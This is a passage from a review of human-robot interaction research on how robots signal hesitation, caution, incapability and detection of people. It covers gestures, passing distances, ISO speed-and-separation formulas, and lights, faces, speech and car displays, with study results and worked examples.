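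Five years later, Moon had more success in *Negotiating with robots* with the *Negotiative Hesitation Generator*, which adjusts the robot's movement as the person responds so that the two can work out who goes first. In experiments designed to cause frequent conflicts over objects, it led to faster resolutions and a significantly better result on the shared task, without endangering the person. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (2021) also reports positive results for the generator compared with a robot that simply stops. The benefit may come from the back-and-forth, since people recognized the earlier gesture as hesitation just as easily and it didn't help.

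In these experiments the reason for the robot's hesitation was easy to see because the person's own hand was in the way. A pause is harder to understand without such a clue. In Knight (2017), 28 people encountered a robot that paused, moved from side to side, or moved forward and back. The pause was the least clear sign of the robot's intent.

A mobile robot can show that it is yielding at a doorway by backing up slightly, but how far it needs to move depends on its size. In *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (2021), Reinhardt and Bengler asked 50 people in virtual reality to set the shortest retreat that would make the yielding clear, using robots from about 18 centimetres to 1.2 metres long. People expected larger robots to back up further, while the viewing angle had only a weak effect. A retreat that works for a small delivery robot might go unnoticed on a large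 one.

Drawing on earlier research, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dance2Hesitate* that a pause or slow approach may suggest caution, uncertainty or deference in one setting, and a malfunction, inefficiency or an obstruction in another. They therefore collected examples of hesitation for specific bodies and tasks. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm by hand towards a Jenga tower, a stack of wooden blocks that falls easily, and produced 66 movements with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy. Fourteen dancers in all recorded 84 reaches with their own arms and 70 whole-body movements.

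The dataset keeps the goal the same while the hesitancy varies, which should help researchers identify what hesitant movements have in common. But no observers judged the recordings, and the dancers were told to express hesitancy. A skilled Jenga player also approaches the tower slowly, even when sure which block to pull, so recordings of dancers being *careful* with the same tower would make a useful comparison.

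### Doubt that the robot really has

The arm in Zhou and colleagues' videos wasn't unsure of anything, since the researchers had chosen its timing. Hough and Schlangen (2017), in *It’s Not What You Do, It’s How You Do It*, instead connected a robot's timing to its actual uncertainty. Their robot picks up puzzle pieces that a person describes aloud. As it listens, it gives each piece a probability of being the one the person means. Its evidence for the likeliest piece is the difference between the two highest probabilities, and it waits above that piece for:

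waiting time = 3 seconds × (1 − evidence)

If the robot gives the green Z-shaped piece a probability of 0.5 and the next piece 0.4, the evidence is 0.1 and the robot waits 2.7 seconds. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, it waits only 0.45 seconds. The arm also moves more slowly when the robot is less confident. In a comparison version, the arm always moved at top speed and waited 1.5 seconds.

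Hough and Schlangen analysed ratings from 11 people who watched videos of both versions and judged the robot's confidence after each piece. Those ratings correlated with the robot's internal confidence at 0.73 when its timing expressed uncertainty and at 0.40 in the comparison version. With either version, people were about equally good at judging how well the robot had understood its instructions.

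The study had only eleven raters, who were told to look for confidence, but it shows that people can judge the degree of a robot's real internal state from its motion alone. A designer could replace the uncertainty in the formula with an estimate of harm, so that the robot waited longer before more dangerous actions. But someone who saw a robot wait 2.7 seconds above a kitchen knife couldn't tell whether it was waiting because the blade was dangerous or because it was uncertain which knife to pick up.

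### Showing that a robot can't do something

A robot can show a physical limit more specifically than it can show doubt. *Expressing Robot Incapability* covers tasks that a robot arm starts but can't complete, such as lifting a cup that is too heavy or opening a locked cabinet. The software calculates how the gripper would have moved if the task had succeeded, then makes other parts of the robot move that way while the gripper stays still. When the cup is too heavy, the gripper stays on it and the elbow rises, as though the arm were straining.

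The software scores the movement of each body part by multiplying the distance it covers by (cos θ)ᵏ, where θ is the angle between that movement and the one the gripper would have made. Raising k lowers the scores of movements in the wrong direction, so a large one is less likely to score highest. Suppose the gripper would have moved straight up, and the elbow can either rise 10 centimetres at 20 degrees from vertical or swing 20 centimetres at 60 degrees. With k = 1, the scores are 9.4 and 10, so the software selects the swing. With k = 3, the value used in the user studies, the scores are 8.3 and 2.5, so it selects the rise.

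In the main study, 120 people watched either these movements or a robot that repeated its failed action. They then judged several possible causes, including wrong ones such as a mechanical failure or software crash, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission. People who saw the straining movements gave the correct cause an average rank of 1.98, compared with 3.02 for those who saw the repeated failures. The share who identified the robot's goal rose from 60 to 95 percent.

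So motion can make people less likely to think that a robot has crashed or is waiting for permission. But it can't show whether the cup is heavy or the arm is weak, and the researchers counted "not strong enough" as a plausible answer. It also can't express problems with perception, so it wouldn't help a lost robot. And the robot's software has to detect a limit before the robot can show it. If the soup robot's motor is failing and the software hasn't detected the problem, people will see only whatever the fault itself does to the movement.

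### Commitment and vigilance

*Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate these impressions. It describes a robot's response to uncertain perception along two dimensions. *Commitment* is how far the robot moves towards completing its task or withdraws from it. *Vigilance* is how much of its movement goes into monitoring and gathering information. Both dimensions run from −1 to 1, and five states lie at the corners and centre of the resulting square.

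| State | Commitment | Vigilance | Movement shown to participants | Chose the intended state (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | −1 | Direct approach with one pause | 47 (85%) |
| Curiosity | 1 | 1 | Approach with two pauses and 20-degree shifts around the target | 29 (53%) |
| Hesitance | About 0 | About 0 | Slow approach with five pauses and three 5-centimetre retreats | 34 (62%) |
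| Fear | −1 | 1 | Four pauses, one abrupt 6-centimetre retreat and a shiver | 38 (69%) |
| Inactivity | −1 | −1 | None, because a motionless arm shows too little to test | Not tested |

The coordinates are for pure forms of each state, and real movements usually fall somewhere in between.

Bector and colleagues turned the dimensions into motion by splitting the gripper's velocity into a part along the line to the target, which represents commitment, and a part at right angles to that line, which represents vigilance. Suppose the gripper is half a metre from a cup and moves at 10 centimetres per second, 30 degrees off the direct line. It approaches the cup at about 8.7 centimetres per second and moves sideways at 5. At that distance, the sideways motion changes the gripper's viewing angle by about 5.7 degrees per second.

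Four basic movements, or *motion primitives*, follow from this split. The gripper can *approach* the target, *pause*, *retreat*, or *probe* by moving around the target at a constant distance. In a fifth movement, the *twitch*, the arm moves its joints while the gripper stays in place and keeps facing the target. A slow twitch can look like a tilt of the head, and a fast one like a shiver.

In one study, 55 participants watched four animations of a robot arm approaching an object. They described each arm in their own words, then chose from confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, none and other. The most common choice for each animation was the state it was meant to show, but 13 people thought the curious arm was hesitant and 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful. In the free descriptions, the most common word for the hesitant arm was "confused". Participants saw all four animations together,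 so they could have matched some labels by elimination. The recognition rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for a single robot in a kitchen.

Participants then compared pairs of animations that differed in one feature. Thirteen of the 20 comparisons produced a significant preference. The arm looked more hesitant when it:

- retreated more often (54 people to 1) or further (42 to 8)
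- paused for longer (36 to 5)
- accelerated more gently on its approach (37 to 5)

The arm also looked more fearful when it retreated more often (45 to 3), paused for longer (37 to 6), paused more often (32 to 12) or approached more gently (37 to 7). A larger shiver made no significant difference, though a small tremor may be hard to see in a video. Since the same changes make a robot look both more hesitant and more fearful, one that pauses longer to look hesitant may also look frightened.

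The list of answers did not include "careful" or "broken", so the study can't show whether people tell doubt from caution or from a fault. The model doesn't have an obvious place for confident caution either. Bector and colleagues calculate the two dimensions from four qualities of movement, which they take from Laban Movement Analysis, a vocabulary for describing how people move:

commitment = c₁ × weight + c₂ × time

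vigilance = v₁ × flow − v₂ × space

Each quality ranges from −1 to 1. High weight means forceful, purposeful movement, high time means sudden movement, high flow means tightly controlled movement, and high space means attention fixed on one thing. The two coefficients in each pair add up to 1.

A robot that carries hot soup well would move purposefully (weight 1) but slowly (time −1), under tight control (flow 1) and with its attention on the bowl (space 1). If all the coefficients are 0.5, its commitment and vigilance are both zero, the same values as pure hesitance in the model. But a hesitant robot in the model is highly uncertain and poorly able to cope, and this one is neither. Bector and colleagues set out to model uncertainty, so the overlap isn't a mistake, but it suggests that a robot expressing caution through slow, controlled movement is likely to look unsure of itself.

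### Hot soup, a lost robot and a failing motor

The diners therefore need some cue besides slowness, such as where the robot looks, how it holds the bowl or which way it walks. The table gives plausible behaviour for each case.

| Added cue | The soup is hot | The robot is lost | A motor is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Looks at the bowl and at people near its path | Looks around the room | Doesn't change |
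| Grip | Steadies the bowl with both hands | Doesn't change | May shift the load to the stronger arm |
| Path | Curves around people and then returns to its route | Wanders or doubles back | Drifts or jerks to one side |

Gaze looks like the most promising cue for telling caution, hesitation and incompetence apart. Suppose a robot serving soup is equally likely to be carrying a hot bowl, to be lost or to have a failing motor, and that it slows down equally often in each case. Seeing it slow down leaves the probability of each explanation at one third. Now suppose the robot looks from the bowl to the nearest diner on 60 percent of trips when the soup is hot, 10 percent when the robot is lost and 5 percent when a motor is failing. Seeing that glance raises the probability of hot soup to 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The percentages are invented, but they show how a cue that is rare under the other explanations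 can help identify why a robot has slowed down.

People pay attention to where robots look. Moon's later experiments found that a robot's gaze affects when a person reaches out to take an object from it. In an online experiment with 167 people, *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* found that gaze patterns, arm speeds and kinds of pause could systematically change how people saw a robot practising a task, including how confident it seemed. Bector and colleagues found that larger shifts around the target made an arm look more curious. But their arm always faced its target, so they didn't test a glance at a hazard. A robot with cameras on every side doesn't need to turn its head, so a diner who waits for a glance could wrongly conclude that it hasn't noticed anyone.

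A changed grip is more ambiguous. Holding the bowl with both hands would help show that the robot isn't lost, but people also hold heavy things with both hands, and slow movement already makes an object seem heavier. A robot with a weak wrist might also use both hands. Zhou and colleagues varied only timing, and *Expressing Robot Incapability* kept the gripper fixed on the object, so neither study shows how people would interpret a changed grip.

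A wider path is good evidence that the robot has detected the diners, because a lost robot would seldom curve around someone and return to its route. It is much weaker evidence that the robot has recognized that the soup is hot, since many robots would keep the same distance from people while carrying a salad. Zhou and colleagues kept the path fixed, and the robot arm in Bector and colleagues' study moved around its target, with no separate hazard to avoid.

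A direct test would show people the same slowdown in all three situations, add one cue at a time, and ask them what they would do next. The test should also include trips where the hazard goes away. If the robot speeds up as soon as the diners lean back from the table, it is unlikely to be lost or to have a failing motor.

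## Distance and speed around people

A robot that keeps well away from people looks careful, whatever it is carrying. *Proxemics* is the study of the distances people keep from one another, and robotics researchers have extended it to the distances between people and robots. The anthropologist Edward Hall proposed it in the 1960s and divided the space around a person into four zones. *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, 2006) summarizes the zones as follows.

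| Zone | Distance from the body | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.45 m | Embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.2 m | Time with family and friends, waiting in line |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.5 m | Business, casual acquaintances |
| Public | Beyond 3.5 m | Public speaking, or no interaction at all |

The distances vary between cultures, and they describe how people treat one another. People don't always treat robots the same way.

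### How close people let a robot come

In an early study, Walters and colleagues tested what distances people found comfortable when they approached a wheeled robot called PeopleBot and when it approached them. About 60 percent of the participants were comfortable at a distance suited to conversation with another person, according to *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021). The other 40 percent went much closer, to a distance that would seem threatening from a stranger. They may have been treating the robot more like furniture.

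Other studies found very different average distances, several of which Mead and Matarić list in *Robots Have Needs Too*. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) tested 30 people with the PR2, a wheeled, two-armed robot, and found averages of 0.25 to 0.52 metres. Walters and colleagues combined results from several robots and situations and reported 0.49 to 0.71 metres. *Human-robot proxemics* (Mumm and Mutlu, 2011) used a humanoid called Wakamaru and found averages of 1.0 to 1.1 metres.

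Part of the spread comes from researchers asking different questions. People let a robot come very close when asked only where they still feel comfortable. Mead and Matarić instead studied conversation, and found an average distance of 0.94 metres with the same PR2.

People will also change their preferred distance to suit the robot. Mead and Matarić had 100 people use speech and pointing to tell a robot which of four boxes to look at. The robot acted as though it understood 40 percent of the instructions. For some participants the successes were spread evenly over all distances, and for others they clustered around one. When participants later chose a distance for the robot, they moved towards where they thought it had understood them best. So they cared about both their personal space and how well the robot could perceive them.

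### What changes the preferred distance

Experience usually reduces the distance people keep from robots. Takayama and Pantofaru found that people who had owned pets or worked with robots needed less space around a robot, while people with negative attitudes towards robots wanted more space when one approached.

The effect of a robot's gaze depends on the person it looks at. In Mumm and Mutlu's experiment, participants who disliked the robot stood further away when it looked at them more, but those who liked it did not. When the PR2 turned its head towards people's faces instead of their legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. A robot that looks at someone to show it has noticed them may therefore make them back away.

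The effect of size is less certain. Walters and colleagues found no difference between robots 1.2 and 1.4 metres tall, but that 20-centimetre gap is small compared with the range from a robot vacuum cleaner to a humanoid. The task mattered more in their trials. People let robots come to about 49 centimetres away for a physical interaction such as handing over an object, compared with 60 centimetres when the robot was only passing.

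People also want more room around a faster robot and feel less comfortable near it, according to research reviewed in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026). According to the review, comfort depends not only on the smallest gap between robot and person but also on timing and how sharply the robot turns.

### Passing someone in a corridor

Pacchierotti and colleagues sent a robot down a corridor 2.5 metres wide towards ten people, one at a time. When the robot was six metres from a person, it steered to the right to show that it had detected them. With the robot moving at 0.6 metres per second and the person walking at a typical 1.4, they would meet three seconds later. The robot aimed for a sideways gap of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres.

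The widest gap got the best average comfort rating, 4.25 out of 5. With only ten participants, the results were not fully significant, and the five with technical backgrounds slightly preferred 0.3 metres. Some participants thought the widest manoeuvre was excessive, and one complained that the robot "was paying too much attention to him".

The comments are more useful than the ratings for understanding visible caution. Participants described the widest manoeuvre as a "clear reaction" to their presence. With the smaller gaps, some said that the robot was just going its own way or hadn't taken them into consideration. But the robot may well have detected them, because it calculated how far to move aside like this:

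sideways movement = desired gap + half the robot's width − the person's existing sideways offset

Suppose the robot is 0.4 metres wide and the desired gap is 0.4 metres. If a person walks 0.1 metres to one side of the robot's line, the robot moves over by the gap plus half its width, minus the person's distance from the line, which is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5 metres. If the person makes room by walking 0.6 metres to the side, the robot doesn't move over at all, so she gets less evidence that it has noticed her. Participants disliked this, and Pacchierotti and colleagues concluded that the robot should always signal detection, even when the gap is already large enough.

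Neggers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, measured comfort over a wider range. In their first experiment, 32 people walked past a humanoid robot at nine distances, measured between the centres of the two bodies. Average comfort rose from 4.12 out of 7 at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110. From about 90 centimetres, more space made no significant difference. A comfort rating of 6 corresponded to a distance of 80 centimetres, which leaves about 36 centimetres between the person and the robot.

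The second experiment used an industrial robot 1.21 metres tall, moving at 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second, and produced usable data from 21 people. Comfort generally fell as the robot went faster. People were also less comfortable when it overtook them (4.55) than when it came towards them (5.51), probably because they couldn't see where it was going.

The slowest speed didn't fit the pattern. At distances of 80 centimetres or more, people were more comfortable with a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second than at 0.35. They may have got tired of waiting for the slower robot to finish. Neggers and colleagues also suggest that people who had seen the robot go much faster couldn't tell why it was now going so slowly. Slowing down may reassure people only when they can see a reason for it, as in the experiments with robot arms and cups.

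The robots in both experiments followed a straight line and never reacted to anyone. Participants who felt comfortable at 110 centimetres were responding to the distance, which would have been the same if the robot's sensors had been off.

### A robot dog that crouches

Posture can make a robot seem safer without changing how far people stay from it. In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) programmed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to move in two ways. In the "dominant" version, it trotted on straight legs with its arm raised, and in the "submissive" version, it crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both versions had the same maximum speed and kept the same clearance from obstacles. Twenty-one people each met the robot 32 times, either head-on in a corridor or where two paths crossed.

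Participants rated Spot slightly safer when it crouched, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.2. But its posture didn't significantly affect how close they came to it in the corridor or how likely they were to cross ahead of it. People who had seen Spot in person rated it a little less safe than those who knew it only from photos and videos. Some said that a stumble or a sudden change of height had made them less confident.

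One participant described the crouching robot as more cautious and slower, and added, "I assume it will detect me on time". Another thought the crouch resembled an animal stalking its prey, and assumed the robot was in its own world and wouldn't move aside. Both drew conclusions about detection from a posture that Hashimoto and colleagues had chosen in advance. The first participant's reasoning is particularly risky because people who expect a robot to detect them may do less to avoid it.

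A robot that stands still can also make people uneasy. According to Hashimoto and colleagues' summary, *Understanding Dynamic Human-Robot Proxemics in the Case of Four-Legged Canine-Inspired Robots* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 32 people in which participants wanted more distance from a motionless robot dog. The participants found the robot's intentions harder to understand and worried that it would suddenly move.

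Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) measured stress directly in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*. They recorded heart activity and skin conductance in 17 people sitting in an apartment while one or two robot dogs walked around. Signs of stress increased when a robot was present, and increased further with two. But the researchers didn't test different distances, so the results can't show how much room the robots should have left.

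Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* that studies of robot dogs' posture and distance mostly measure how people feel rather than whether they can predict what the robot will do. The difference matters because a person can feel safe next to a robot that hasn't detected her.

### Comfortable distance and protective distance

A *comfortable distance* is one that a person is happy with. A *protective distance* is large enough for the robot to stop before it touches the person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out a formula for the second in ISO/TS 15066, its technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and has since taken it into the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025. The method is called *speed and separation monitoring*. If speeds stay constant until the robot brakes, the required gap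 is:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + A

- v_h is the speed at which the person approaches. If the system doesn't measure it, the designer has to assume 1.6 metres per second.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake.
- T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- B is the distance it covers while braking.
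- A is the sum of three allowances: how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it, the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and the uncertainty in the robot's.

The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so v_h is multiplied by the sum of the two times. The table applies the formula to a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and allowances of 0.2 metres. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop from the higher speed and 0.1 seconds from the lower one.

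| Part of the gap | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.02 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required gap | 1.09 m | about 0.57 m |

More than half of the gap in both columns comes from the person's walking. Slowing the robot down nearly halves the required gap, mainly because a slow robot stops sooner, so the person has less time to walk into it. A robot that monitors its distance from people can keep working as someone approaches, as long as it slows down enough. If it is moving at full speed and the person comes within 1.09 metres, it has to slow down or stop.

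Comfort is a poor guide to whether a gap is protective. Takayama and Pantofaru's averages of 0.25 to 0.52 metres are all smaller than the gap that even the slow robot in the example needs. Someone who has worked next to a robot for a year may be happy to stand even closer, but the robot still needs the same distance to stop.

The conflict is obvious in corridors. Suppose a robot passes someone with 0.4 metres of clear space, and the allowances take up 0.2 metres of it. If the person suddenly turned and walked into the robot at 1.6 metres per second, she would cover the remaining 0.2 metres in an eighth of a second. The robot would have to react and stop within that time, even if it wasn't moving towards her. Another method in ISO's rules for such close work limits the force and pressure of any contact so that a collision doesn't injure the person.

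A distance that protects people can still make them uncomfortable. Someone who doesn't know how quickly the robot brakes can't tell that a gap of 1.09 metres is enough, and may be alarmed when a large machine comes that close before slowing down.

### What a wide berth reveals

A household robot that follows a fixed rule to stay 1.09 metres from everyone will pass a guest at the same distance whether it is carrying a bare carving knife or a towel. The knife could injure her badly if she stumbled into it, while the towel could hardly hurt her. The gap is evidence that the robot detected her, but it would be the same if the robot's software couldn't tell a knife from a towel.

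The separation formula doesn't account for how much harm a collision would do. A designer should measure the gap from the tip of the blade, which adds to the space the robot needs, but a wooden spoon of the same length would add just as much.

A robot that recognizes that a knife is dangerous might keep farther from people while carrying one, but keeping its distance once is only weak evidence of that recognition. Suppose that half of all household robots adjust to what they are carrying, keeping two metres away with a knife and one metre with a towel. The other half follow fixed rules, and half of those always keep two metres away while the rest always keep one. If a robot with a knife passes at two metres, the probability that it adjusts to its load is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. If the same robot then passes at one metre with a towel, the probability rises to 1, because a fixed-rule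 robot would not change its distance. A visitor learns most from the difference between the two trips and can't make that comparison after seeing only the first.

Even a robot that adjusts its distance or speed may be following a simple rule about knives, like the patrol software that rated every knife as highly dangerous. Comparing a bare knife with a sheathed one would help show whether the robot had judged the danger or just identified the object.

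Sometimes a robot keeps a larger distance because a person, rather than the robot, has recognized the danger. ISO 10218-2 requires whoever installs an industrial robot to assess the risks of the whole application, including the tool and the objects it handles. An installer who sees that the robot will carry blades may sensibly set a larger distance for every trip. But if the installer set a smaller distance for a job expected to involve only towels, the robot will keep that distance even if it picks up a knife.

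A robot may also keep its distance for reasons unrelated to danger. Mead and Matarić report that the speech and gesture recognition systems they tested worked well together only at 1.5 to 2.5 metres. A robot that stands two metres from a person may be there to keep the person's whole arm in view.

A narrow gap is also weak evidence that the robot has missed the danger. In a hallway 1.2 metres wide, a robot carrying a knife can't keep far from anyone it passes. It could wait at the end of the hallway, or turn the blade away and pass slowly. Turning the blade away would be better evidence that it recognized the danger, because a robot carrying a towel would have little reason to turn the towel away.

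### What safety standards require robots to communicate

The separation formula allows for the possibility that a person will keep walking towards the robot until it stops, so the gap has to be large enough even if she hasn't seen the robot. This is a sound basis for protection because a distracted or frightened person might keep walking. But the formula doesn't require the robot to communicate anything, so a robot can keep the required gap and still leave her unsure whether it has detected her.

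The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself, required robots designed for collaborative operation to show a visual indication while they were operating that way. An indicator like this shows which mode the robot is in, but it can stay lit whether or not the robot has detected anyone, and it looks the same whether the robot is holding a knife or a towel.

The formula also suits humanoids poorly because it assumes that a stopped robot is safe. A robot that has to balance can fall after it stops walking. If a machine as tall as Digit 5 toppled stiffly forwards, its head could land about 1.8 metres from its feet, well beyond the 1.09-metre gap in the example. Digit 5 squats near people, which shortens that reach. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively control their stability. It could also specify what these robots should signal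 before they step, squat or sit.

Research offers the drafters limited help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with fewer on standards or on social and ethical questions. It also found that work on key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

Pacchierotti and colleagues recommend that a robot signal when it has detected a person. A requirement to do this would be fairly easy to test. An inspector could walk towards the robot from several directions, including some where the gap was already large enough, and check that it signalled each time. A requirement to signal that it has recognized danger would be harder to test. The person, path and distance would have to stay the same while the robot carried a knife on some trips and a towel on others.

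## Lights, sounds and words that announce caution

When a robot has detected someone but already has plenty of room to pass her, it can't show this by moving aside, but it can flash a light or speak. An *explicit signal* is a light, sound, text or spoken phrase that designers add only to communicate. Motion has a practical effect as well as communicating. Braking for a pedestrian makes a car less dangerous to her even if she doesn't understand why it is slowing down, but just lighting up the word "Braking" doesn't. Explicit signals also take less time than a detour, because a robot can flash a light without changing anything else it does.

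*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) tested what an explicit signal adds to a robot's motion. Twelve people repeatedly crossed paths with a small wheeled robot while wearing a vibrating device. Three short pulses meant the robot would let the person go first, and one long vibration meant it would not. The table shows how often people walked in front of the robot.

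| What the robot did | Walked in front when the robot was yielding | Walked in front when it wasn't yielding | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only avoided collisions | 33% | 55% | 3.33 |
| Planned its motion using a model of how people respond | 72% | 50% | 4.58 |
| Planned its motion and sent vibrations | 94% | 11% | 6.58 |

Planned motion helped people see that the robot was yielding, because the robot slowed down early. It hardly helped when the robot wasn't yielding, and people still walked in front of it half the time. A robot that isn't going to yield can signal little through its motion, so the vibration was most useful as a warning.

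### Spot's body language, lights and words

Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged robot. They recruited 210 people online and showed each ten short videos from a set of 78. In the videos, Spot approached a crosswalk, turned, passed someone or started to move. In some, it leaned or pointed its arm towards a turn, or bowed, crouched or sat to show that it was yielding. In others, it used lights, or displayed or spoke a phrase such as "turning left" or "pedestrian crossing". Participants predicted what Spot would do next by choosing from six answers, including "other", and rated their confidence and trust from 1 to 7.

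Participants predicted the next action correctly about 14 percent of the time with no signal, 44 percent with body motion, 58 percent with lights, 82 percent with speech and 88 percent with text. Random guessing among the six answers would give about 17 percent, so people did no better than chance without a signal, yet they rated their confidence at about 4.7. With body motion, they were right about three times as often but slightly less confident, at about 4.2. People may therefore be poor judges of whether they have understood a robot's movements. With speech and text, confidence rose above 5.5.

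Adding a second, matching signal didn't make people more accurate than text or speech alone, though confidence was highest, at about 6.1, with two matching explicit signals. The researchers also made some signals conflict, such as displaying "turning right" while Spot's body turned left. People were less confident than when the signals matched, especially if the body contradicted a light or words. But they were still at least as confident as with no signal, and their trust fell only slightly. Trust generally varied little, averaging about 4.5 with no signal and just over 5 with text or speech, and the differences were not statistically significant.

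The test favoured words, because someone who reads "turning left" can match it to "turn left", one of the six possible answers. The researchers also enlarged the display to make it visible to viewers, and they warn that online video may exaggerate how well explicit signals work. On a real street, a passer-by may be behind the robot, may not hear it over the traffic, or may not understand the language it uses. The robot's body is visible from most sides, and the researchers had not optimized Spot's movements, so better body language might narrow the gap.

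Participants also had to predict only what Spot would do, not why. The phrase "pedestrian crossing" came closest of all the signals to showing that the robot had noticed someone.

### A watchful face and an angry one

*Investigating the Effect of LED Signals and Emotional Displays* (Ibrahim, Kshirsagar et al., 2025) tested whether a face adds anything to a robot's warning light. Participants assembled blocks as quickly as they could while a robot arm delivered more blocks to the same table. A green light on the arm meant the arm would stop if a hand got in its way, and a red light meant it would not.

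Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One had only the lights. Another also had a tablet with a neutral face. If a collision became possible, the face turned watchful under the green light and angry under the red light. In the last version, the tablet's background also turned the same colour as the light before the arm moved.

These faces depended on what the system had detected, since cameras tracked markers on the participant's glove. Both faces showed that the system had detected the hand, but the watchful face meant it would stop and the angry face meant it would keep going. A machine that shows it has detected someone therefore won't always act cautiously.

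Participants found the robot more interactive with the first kind of face than with lights alone (6.4 out of 9 compared with 4.8). But they were no better at anticipating collisions with either kind of face (average ratings of 6.8 and 6.6) than with lights alone (6.7). They also didn't keep their hands out of the arm's path more reliably or finish sooner. One likely reason is that the expression changed only once a collision was possible, which is too late to help anyone anticipate it. Another is that people were busy with the blocks. One participant said the face encouraged more caution, but another "barely paid attention" to the robot.

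Faces may still make a robot's intentions somewhat clearer. Ratings of clarity rose from 5.7 with lights alone to 7.1 and 6.8 with the faces. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 18 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The study began with 27 people, but the researchers discarded the data from nine because of software faults, some of which stopped the lights or the tablet from working properly. A signal that needs its own hardware can fail while the robot keeps moving, and a person waiting for a red light may take its absence to mean that there is no danger.

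### Few signals are about danger

*How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers and found 172 separate messages that researchers had designed robots to communicate.

| What the message is about | Number of messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is going to do | 93 | 54% |
| The robot's own state, such as "moving" or "stopped" | 27 | 16% |
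| What the robot needs a person to do | 27 | 16% |
| Where a person should direct their attention | 13 | 8% |
| What the robot perceives around it | 12 | 7% |

Only the last group, which comes from eight papers, directly shows whether a robot has detected something in its surroundings. For example, a projector outlines the objects on a table that the robot has detected. The outline doesn't show how severe the robot judges any danger to be. The review has no category for a robot's judgment that something is dangerous. One of the closest examples is a robot that makes a sound when it detects a possible collision, which the review classifies as a call for attention.

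The reviewers searched for papers about robot motion, so they were bound to find more messages about motion than about danger, but the gap is still large. Researchers designed 94 of the messages for people supervising a robot and only 23 for bystanders.

### Displays on automated cars

Researchers have studied explicit signals much more in automated cars, which Pascher and colleagues left out. An *external human-machine interface* is a display on the outside of a car, such as a light band or a text panel, that communicates with people on the street. It is usually meant to replace the nod or wave a driver might give to let a pedestrian cross.

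When these displays work, people cross sooner and feel safer. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found that a display led pedestrians to cross earlier and more confidently. *Highly Automated Vehicles' Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians*, by Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues, reports similar patterns in Germany, Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands and Britain. People were more willing to cross when a light band showed the car's intention than when the light never changed or there was no light.

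A display can also keep people from mistaking caution for a fault. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025), some pedestrians who saw a car yield without a display thought it had malfunctioned. Displays that projected the cars' intended paths increased trust, but nine participants had trouble reading the projections quickly when a car changed what it was doing.

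### When the display is wrong

Crossing sooner is a benefit only if the car stops. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people each made 12 crossings in virtual reality. A green walking figure on the car meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For nine of them, the display was wrong on the ninth crossing.

People followed the display in all 207 runs where it was correct. Nobody crossed in the nine runs where it was wrong, whether the car showed a green figure but didn't slow down or showed a yellow hand but came to a complete stop. So people seem to have crossed only when the display and the car's motion agreed. Trust dropped sharply after the error but recovered on the next run. Afterwards, only two of the nine people who had seen the error said that the car hadn't behaved as they expected.

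*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment with a more worrying result. Sixty people used a simulator that surrounded them with projected images of a street, and each made 50 crossings in front of a car that approached at 48 kilometres per hour. A pulsing white light band meant that the car was yielding. Participants saw the light 18 times in the first 36 crossings, and the car stopped every time. On the 37th crossing, the light came on but the car kept going.

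Thirty-five percent of participants walked into the road. This figure excludes seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. The light came on when the car was 38 metres away, less than three seconds before it arrived, and walking across the lane takes about three seconds at a normal pace. Some people noticed that the car wasn't slowing down and stepped back, but others were more than a metre into the road as it passed, and it would have hit them.

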